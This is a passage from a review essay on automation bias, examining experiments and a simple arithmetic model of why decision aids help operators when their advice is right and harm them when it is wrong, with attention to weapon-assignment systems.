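Both aids reduced workload. Users of the aid that advised did worse on the parts of the task they still had to do by hand, but users of the aid that acted did not. However, people were less likely to notice the error when the software had acted on it. Immediately after the error, they also classified vessels less accurately than people who had never had an aid, though they did as well as those people once they had to work by hand.

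This is the opposite of the life-support result, where the most automated aid caused trouble only once it was no longer available. An average that treats breakdowns and wrong output as one kind of failure would hide both results. In both experiments, though, the harm appeared when the software acted and not when it only recommended.

Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, found a similar drawback with 204 students in a simulation of air traffic control. The students had to keep aircraft from coming too close to each other. For half of them, the software highlighted pairs of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student had to judge whether the two would conflict. For the other half, the software resolved conflicts by moving one aircraft to a higher altitude. In both groups, the software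 handled 24 of 30 conflicts correctly and missed the same six.

Students with the highlighting were faster to resolve the conflicts that the software had missed. Griffiths and colleagues call this return to manual, but the software was still running and did not alert students to the misses, so the six events have more in common with wrong-advice trials. The study also had no group that received a recommendation and had to approve it, which is the stage between an aid that informs and one that acts. Students whose software acted had only two conflicts to resolve by hand in each half-hour session, while the others had to judge highlighted pairs throughout. The difference in speed may therefore come from a lack of practice or attention, which would be less of a problem for an operator who has to approve each recommendation.

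### A newer and much larger pool

In *AutoAnalysis*, a 2026 meta-analysis that draws on far more data, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone used AI agents to find and analyse experiments in which people worked with generative AI (software that produces text or images). The October 2026 version covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers.

People with AI did better than people without it, by about half a standard deviation (*g* = 0.53). If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 70 percent of people working alone. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.35). An earlier analysis by the same researchers, mostly of older kinds of AI, found the same pattern.

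The first result supports the claim that computer help improves performance on average, even though the help is sometimes wrong. The second shows that people often fail to get the full benefit of a good aid, for instance because they reject correct advice. This is not always true, since people and software together did better than either alone in the vehicle task and the 2012 battlefield experiment. Results also varied widely among the AI experiments.

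Vaccaro and colleagues do not report separate results for right and wrong advice, or for aids that provide information and those that recommend actions. They also excluded simple rule-based aids and experiments in which the researchers only pretended to have an AI. These exclusions rule out most experiments in which the researcher scripts each error and knows exactly what the operator saw. The larger pool therefore does not fill the main gap in the 2014 analysis.

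The benefit of automation is better supported than the harm, although much of the evidence for the benefit compares having an aid with having none. The evidence of harm when automation breaks down comes mainly from students and is clearest where software carried out actions for them. An operator who still has to choose or approve each weapon assignment may not face that harm. Neither meta-analysis estimates the harm from wrong advice. The claim that wrong advice does more harm than wrong information depends on individual experiments, chiefly those with aircraft, icing and the simulated battlefield, and the first submarine study is evidence against it.

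## Why advice helps when right and harms when wrong

An operator who sometimes copies a recommendation without checking it will do better when the recommendation is right and worse when it is wrong. The size of both effects can be calculated without knowing why the operator copies, but psychology is needed to explain how often people copy and why they might copy a wrong recommendation more readily than they accept a wrong fact.

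### One habit with two effects

In this model, *p* is the aid's reliability, *m* is the operator's accuracy without an aid, and *r* is the share of recommendations the operator follows without checking. On all other trials, the operator ignores the aid and works the problem out alone.

| Trials | Operator's accuracy | With *p* = 0.8, *m* = 0.8, *r* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice | *r* + (1 − *r*)*m* | 0.94 |
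| Wrong advice | (1 − *r*)*m* | 0.24 |
| All trials | *rp* + (1 − *r*)*m* | 0.80 |

The operator in this example gains 14 points on four trials out of five and loses 56 on the fifth, so the aid changes nothing on average.

Compared with working alone, right advice adds *r*(1 − *m*) to accuracy and wrong advice subtracts *rm*, where *r* is how often a person follows the advice and *m* is their accuracy without it. Both effects grow in proportion to *r*, so following advice more often increases the loss along with the gain. People who are already good at a task gain little from right advice and can lose a lot from wrong advice. The loss is as large as the gain for someone who is right half the time without an aid, four times as large for someone who is right 80 percent of the time, and 19 times as large at 95 percent.

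Over all trials, the aid changes accuracy by *r*(*p* − *m*), where *r* is the share of recommendations followed blindly, *p* is the aid's reliability and *m* is the operator's accuracy without it. Blind following therefore helps on average only if the aid is more reliable than the operator, and in that case following it more often helps more. For example, an operator who is right 80 percent of the time and can't tell good recommendations from bad would be most accurate by always following an aid that is right 90 percent of the time. That operator would get every wrong-advice trial wrong, so a poor score on those trials doesn't prove carelessness.

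*Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025) describes a model by Wickens and colleagues with a similar condition. In this model, how much people depend on an aid is affected by its reliability, its transparency, the degree of automation and the difficulty of the problem. This dependence affects joint performance when the aid does better than the person would alone.

If people follow the aid at the same rate whether it is right or wrong, their average accuracy always lies between *m* and *p*, so it never exceeds the better of the two. In Rieger and Manzey's 2022 experiments on time pressure, people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone. The model produces this result whenever the aid is better than its users and they overrule it more or less at random.

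### Following right advice more often than wrong

Now suppose the operator follows 70 percent of the right recommendations without further work but only 30 percent of the wrong ones, because some of the wrong ones look odd. Accuracy is still 94 percent when the advice is right. When it is wrong, accuracy is 0.7 × 0.8, or 56 percent. The average is 86.4 percent, compared with 80 percent for either the operator or the aid alone.

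Following the advice less often would not have achieved this, because the balance between gain and loss changes only when the operator can tell right advice from wrong. An operator who followed 30 percent of all recommendations, right or wrong, would also score 56 percent when the advice was wrong, but only 86 percent when it was right, and the average would return to 80 percent.

How much of this ability an operator needs depends on the aid. If the operator follows a share *a* of the right recommendations and a share *b* of the wrong ones, the aid raises average accuracy when

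*a*/*b* > (1 − *p*)*m* / (*p*(1 − *m*)).

With *p* and *m* both at 0.8, the right-hand side is 1, so any ability to tell correct advice from wrong advice helps. If the aid is right only 60 percent of the time, the right-hand side rises to about 2.7. The operator who follows 70 percent of correct advice and 30 percent of wrong advice has a ratio of 2.3 and would average 78.8 percent accuracy, slightly worse than the 80 percent expected when working alone.

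Two earlier experiments give very different results on this measure. In the 2012 version of the battlefield task, accuracy was about 83 percent without an aid, 91 percent with right advice and 81 percent with wrong advice. These scores imply that people blindly followed about 45 percent of the right recommendations and 3 percent of the wrong ones. If practice had raised their unaided accuracy to 88 percent, the shares would be about 22 and 8 percent. Either way, they were good at telling right advice from wrong, presumably because they had the map.

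Pilots in the icing simulator avoided a stall 70 percent of the time without an aid, 82 percent with a correct display and 11 percent with a wrong one. These results are consistent with pilots following the display about 84 percent of the time whether it was right or wrong, if those who followed a correct display still stalled on about one approach in six. This fit is only an illustration, because two adjustable numbers can fit almost any two results. But the stall rates give no evidence that the pilots could tell a wrong display from a correct one.

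An overall average can't distinguish operators who always follow advice from those who follow it selectively. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka gives scores of 83.68 percent for people without an aid and 88.67 percent for people with one that was 88 percent reliable. An operator who always followed the aid would score 88 percent. An operator who followed half of its right recommendations and a quarter of its wrong ones, and otherwise did as well as people without an aid, would score about the same. But on trials where the aid was wrong, the first operator would score zero and the second about 63 percent.

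### What the arithmetic leaves out

The model assumes that following wrong advice always leads to a wrong choice. This is true of a single recommendation, but an operator can follow a wrong status and still choose correctly. The model also assumes that operators who don't follow the aid are as accurate as they would have been without it. That may not hold in a ten-second task, where someone who considers a recommendation and then rejects it has less time left.

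A third assumption is that people find the problem equally hard whether the advice is right or wrong. If the same clutter on a radar screen confuses both the software and the operator, *m* will be lower on the trials where the advice is wrong and the operator has to find the answer unaided. Accuracy with wrong advice will then be lower than the formula gives.

People also follow advice at different rates on different problems. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025), participants categorising shapes were more likely to ask for the aid's help, and more open to its influence, when the shapes were difficult. This habit can raise accuracy even if people can't spot wrong advice. Suppose half the problems are easy, with unaided accuracy of 95 percent, and half are hard, with 65 percent. The aid is right on 80 percent of both. An operator who follows 50 percent of recommendations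 on easy problems and 90 percent on hard ones averages 83 percent accuracy, compared with 80 percent for one who follows 70 percent on both, because more of the copying happens on hard problems, where the operator's own judgment is worse than the aid's.

The formulas apply to wrong information as well as wrong advice. An operator who believes a false diagnosis and acts on it has followed the aid, just like one who accepts a bad recommendation. If advising does more harm than informing, it must make operators follow the aid more often, make it harder for them to tell good output from bad, or both. The psychological explanations differ over how it might do so.

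### Less checking

The most obvious explanation is that people who receive advice look at less of the raw data. Manzey and colleagues could measure this in their life-support experiment from the readings students opened. For every fault, they worked out which readings a student needed to confirm the diagnosis. The simplest faults required two readings, others required three or four, and the hardest required two readings and two test actions, such as adjusting the system to see how it responded.

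While the aid was correct, students made about 93.5 percent of the necessary checks, and this share did not fall over the three blocks. They opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential. Manzey and colleagues think the students were learning to check efficiently. A designer who counted only total clicks would have mistaken this drop for growing carelessness.

The kind of aid affected the number of checks only on the hardest faults. On those, the group whose software carried out repairs made significantly fewer checks than the other two groups. These students usually opened the readings but skipped the test actions. They were also the only students who never had to operate the system by hand during repairs while they had the aid, and the researchers suggest that the habit of not operating it carried over to their checking.

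The times were similar to each other except in the same group:

| Aid | Time to a correct repair order |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 28.3 s |
| Diagnosis and list of actions | 28.5 s |
| Diagnosis, list and automatic repair | 20.9 s |

All three groups received the same diagnosis, so the diagnosis cannot explain the faster approval. Students checked less when the software would also carry out the repair, but not when it only added a list of actions to the diagnosis. However, the list only told students how to repair a fault that the diagnosis had already named. A ranking of weapons would save users from comparing the options themselves, which the list did not do, so the result is weak evidence about that kind of advice.

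Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed earlier experiments and explained both complacency and automation bias largely by attention. Complacency means monitoring or checking automation too little because one expects it to work. According to their review, it occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Manzey and colleagues' students were in this position because, besides repairing faults, they had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appeared about twice a minute.

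On this account, how much people check depends on the operator, the situation and the automation together. An operator with one target may check a recommendation carefully, but accept the same recommendation without checking it when five targets appear at once. Heavy workload can't fully explain commission errors, though, because the students in the vehicle task had one mission at a time and still accepted more than a quarter of the wrong recommendations.

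### Looking at a reading and missing it

Eleven students opened every necessary reading and still followed the false diagnosis. They either saw the contradiction and trusted the software anyway, or looked at the readings without taking them in.

The time students spent on each reading favours the second possibility. Those who rejected the false diagnosis spent longer on each reading than when the aid was correct, while those who followed it spent the same time as usual. The extra time would be expected of people who had found a conflict. Manzey and colleagues compare the followers' behaviour to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something they are looking at.

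The researchers tested the idea in a second experiment with 88 students, who all used the software that carried out repairs. At the end of the session, the software gave a false diagnosis. As soon as a student had accepted or rejected it, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked the student which diagnosis the software had proposed, which readings the student had checked and how those readings related to each other.

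Eleven students followed the false diagnosis:

| What the student had done | Students |
|---|---|
| Had not checked everything necessary | 6 |
| Had checked everything but could not correctly recall the evidence | 4 |
| Had checked everything and knew that it contradicted the software | 1 |

Three of the four students with faulty recall said that the nitrogen flow had been normal. It would have been if the software's diagnosis had been correct, but their screens showed a much lower flow. The student who knew of the contradiction could not give a clear reason for following the software. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four could not recall everything they had checked.

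This is a sample of only four students, and they were questioned after the decision. Some may have read the number correctly but later misremembered it as the value that fitted their decision. Even so, in 10 of the 11 commission errors, the participant either did not check or did not correctly remember what they had checked. In only one did the participant knowingly follow the software against the evidence.

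The follow-rate model counts students who open a reading without taking it in as following the software, just like those who never open it. A record of clicks therefore underestimates *r*, but one can estimate the true rate from accuracy instead. In the first experiment, 57 percent of the students with an aid diagnosed the last fault correctly, compared with 93 percent of those without one. This implies that about 38 percent of the students with an aid followed its false diagnosis, although students had been carrying out more than 90 percent of the checks.

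The finding also means that raw data offers only limited protection against wrong advice. A display that puts distances or ammunition counts next to the advice lets operators check it, but a hurried operator may glance at "2 shells" and misread it as the number the recommendation led them to expect.

### How rare errors affect reliance

Another explanation is that people rely more on an aid the less often they see it fail. Onnasch and colleagues link over-reliance to the long time a reliable aid usually works well before its first error. This explanation fits the result of the battlefield simulation, where wrong advice did more harm when it came from the 80 percent aid than from the 60 percent one.

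It follows from the arithmetic if people adjust their rate of following to the aid's reliability. As a simple case, suppose operators with an unaided accuracy of 80 percent blindly follow 60 percent of the recommendations from an aid that is right 60 percent of the time, 80 percent from one that is right 80 percent of the time, and so on:

| Reliability and rate of following | Accuracy, right advice | Accuracy, wrong advice | Accuracy, all trials |
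|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 92% | 32% | 68% |
| 80% | 96% | 16% | 80% |
| 95% | 99% | 4% | 94% |

As the aid improves, overall accuracy rises, but accuracy on trials with wrong advice falls. People's greater trust in better aids is enough to explain this paradox.

Manzey and colleagues' second experiment separated two things that can make errors seem rare: a long run of correct output and never having seen a failure at all. The final false diagnosis came after either five or 20 correct ones, and half of the students had also met a false diagnosis at the start of the session. The table gives the number who followed the final one:

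| Correct diagnoses before the final error | No earlier error | One earlier error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

An earlier error reduced the number from nine of 44 to two of 44. Manzey and colleagues report this difference as significant (*p* < .03), but the usual correction for small counts raises the *p*-value to about .05, so the result is borderline. Over the longer sessions, students who had met an early error also carried out more of the necessary checks (97.4 percent, compared with 92.0 percent for those who had not).

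Students reported much less trust after the early error, and their trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. They still checked almost everything throughout, so stated trust may be a poor guide to how carefully people check. The researchers suggest that letting operators experience failures in training may protect against automation bias. That would be an inexpensive measure for a weapon-assignment aid, but the students used the diagnostic aid for about two hours at most, so the study can't show whether the effect would last through months of correct output.

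The number of consecutive correct diagnoses before the false one made no significant difference. Among students who had never seen an error, fewer followed the false diagnosis after 20 correct ones than after five. Over a few hours, at least, seeing an error mattered more than the number of correct diagnoses that followed it.

*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* reproduces several of these general patterns with a simulated network of simple connected units that learns from experience. The model accounts for complacency, the effects of variable reliability and complex tasks, and the benefit of occasionally returning control to the operator. This kind of learning applies to any output that is usually right, so it gives no reason to expect more complacency about recommendations than about diagnoses or distances.

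### When the software does the comparison

An operator given an unsorted list of weapons has to read the figures to compare them. With a ranking, the operator no longer has to work out the value of each option, so reading the figures becomes optional. Cummings and Guerlain make this argument in describing how a recommendation lets Tomahawk operators skip steps that would have given them knowledge they need.

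Unlike complacency, this explanation predicts a jump between informing and advising. The operator with the unsorted list checks some of the raw data while choosing, whereas the operator with a ranking has to make a separate effort to check any of it. The jump should be large when the operator would still have a lot to compare after getting the facts, and small when the facts already determine what to do.

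The experiments fit this prediction fairly well:

| Task | Work left once the operator accepts the information | Extra harm from wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Life support | Carry out the known repair | None detected |
| Icing | Apply the known remedy | At most 22 points |
| Aircraft identification | Apply a short rule about firing | 15 points |
| Battlefield | Compare pairings by distance | Drastic fall with decision aids, not with the information aid |

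The vehicle task also fits this explanation. Its bar charts showed each vehicle's final scores, so most of the comparison was done before the software recommended anything. Adding a recommendation made people only slightly worse at judging whether the information was accurate.

But the explanation came after the results, and the weaknesses of these experiments also weaken it. The first submarine study may be an exception, because its students coped with wrong recommendations even though they had to track several vessels.

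Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke (2025) make a related argument, without new experimental data, in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* They use "cognitive engagement" to mean actively analysing information instead of receiving it passively. With most systems that make recommendations, people start from the software's answer and then try to make sense of it. Holmberg and colleagues call this backward reasoning and consider it a possible source of bias. Asking people for their own judgment first does not remove the problem, because they still have to interpret the software's separate analysis afterwards.

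They discuss two alternatives. "Evaluative AI" presents evidence for and against each option without recommending one. In the artillery example, it would show that Cedar's shells arrive first but that Cedar has only eight of them. A "reflection machine" asks operators about their analysis, such as whether they have considered how many shells will remain for a second target. Evaluative AI protects operators better from misjudging evidence than from false evidence, since it would still show the wrong number of shells if the software's ammunition figure were out of date.

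Holmberg and colleagues accept that extensive automation may be best when time is short or little is at stake. Weapon assignment combines short time with very high stakes, so their guidance favors extensive automation on the first count and weighs against it on the second. A question that takes five seconds to consider would take half the time available in the battlefield task, but little of the ten minutes a Tomahawk operator may have.

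### Remembering a choice one did not make

People tend to remember an answer better when they worked it out themselves than when they were given it. Operators who choose weapons themselves may therefore know more about the state of a battle than operators who approve recommendations. This explanation also predicts that operators' knowledge drops abruptly when automation goes from giving information to recommending a choice, because operators who are given only information still make the choice themselves.

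Two findings count against this explanation. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, found better situation awareness and lower workload when software selected the options. Students in the first life-support experiment also diagnosed faults faster after losing the aid than before they had used it, even though the software had supplied the diagnoses while they had it.

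Poor memory of earlier choices could not have caused the harm in the battlefield simulation, because the right answer for each map did not depend on the previous one. Memory would matter more in a real Tomahawk strike, where redirecting one missile changes which targets the others should cover. An operator who approved the first three changes without thinking may misjudge the fourth, even if the software gives no further wrong advice. Experiments that present separate problems can't detect this harm.

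### A boundary or a slope

The explanations lead to different expectations about what happens when an aid moves from informing to advising:

| Explanation | Expected change in harm from wrong output |
|---|---|
| Less checking, because attention goes elsewhere | Gradual, as the aid does more and other tasks take up more attention |
| More reliance, because errors are rare | None from the move itself; harm depends on the aid's record |
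| The software supplies the comparison | A jump when it starts to attach values to options |
| Weaker memory for choices one did not make | A jump when it starts to choose, but only on later, connected problems |

On the view that automation varies by degree, information can do as much harm as advice if it replaces as much work. Slides on automation hosted by NASA describe the level of automation as how much mental and physical work the software replaces. One of their examples is a display that hides all nearby air traffic except the aircraft likely to be the greatest threat. This display recommends nothing, but a pilot cannot tell from it if the software picked the wrong aircraft. Holmberg and colleagues also treat their levels as examples on a continuous scale, and expect people to become somewhat less engaged as soon as software takes over the analysis.

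How the automation's output is described to the operator may matter as well as how much work it replaces. Saad and Meyer (2025), in *Context-Based Human Influence and Causal Responsibility for Assisted Decision-Making*, note that earlier work on responsibility in human-machine systems had ignored how designers present the automation's role to users. They adapted a mathematical model of the human contribution to outcomes to include this context, and compared its predictions with the behaviour of 400 people in a detection task with an aid. If presentation affects how much people contribute, the word "recommended" next to a weapon could make operators follow the advice more often, even when the list and its figures stay the same.

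People may also use the same aid differently from trial to trial. In *Automated decision aids*, Loft (2023) used a computational model to distinguish an aid that serves as an adviser from one that more directly triggers the response, at several levels of reliability. In an air traffic control task, people were more accurate with an aid than without one when it was correct, and made more errors when it was incorrect. In models of this type, evidence for each answer builds up until one answer reaches a threshold. Advice can therefore influence a decision without determining it, whereas the follow-rate model counts each recommendation as either copied or ignored. An operator who leans towards the advice will reject it when the contrary evidence is strong and follow it when that evidence is weak, so clear raw data should reduce the harm from wrong advice even if trust in the aid stays the same.

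Testing whether the harm starts at a particular point or grows gradually would require changing the display in small steps while keeping the fault and the raw data constant. A weapon-assignment experiment could give every group the same table of distances and arrival times. One group would see only the table, another would also see a score for each weapon, a third would see the rows sorted by score, and a fourth would see the top row marked "recommended". If the harm occurs because the display compares the weapons for the operator, most of it should appear when the scores are added. If attention is the cause, each step should add a little harm, and the harm at every step should be greater when operators also have to answer radio messages.
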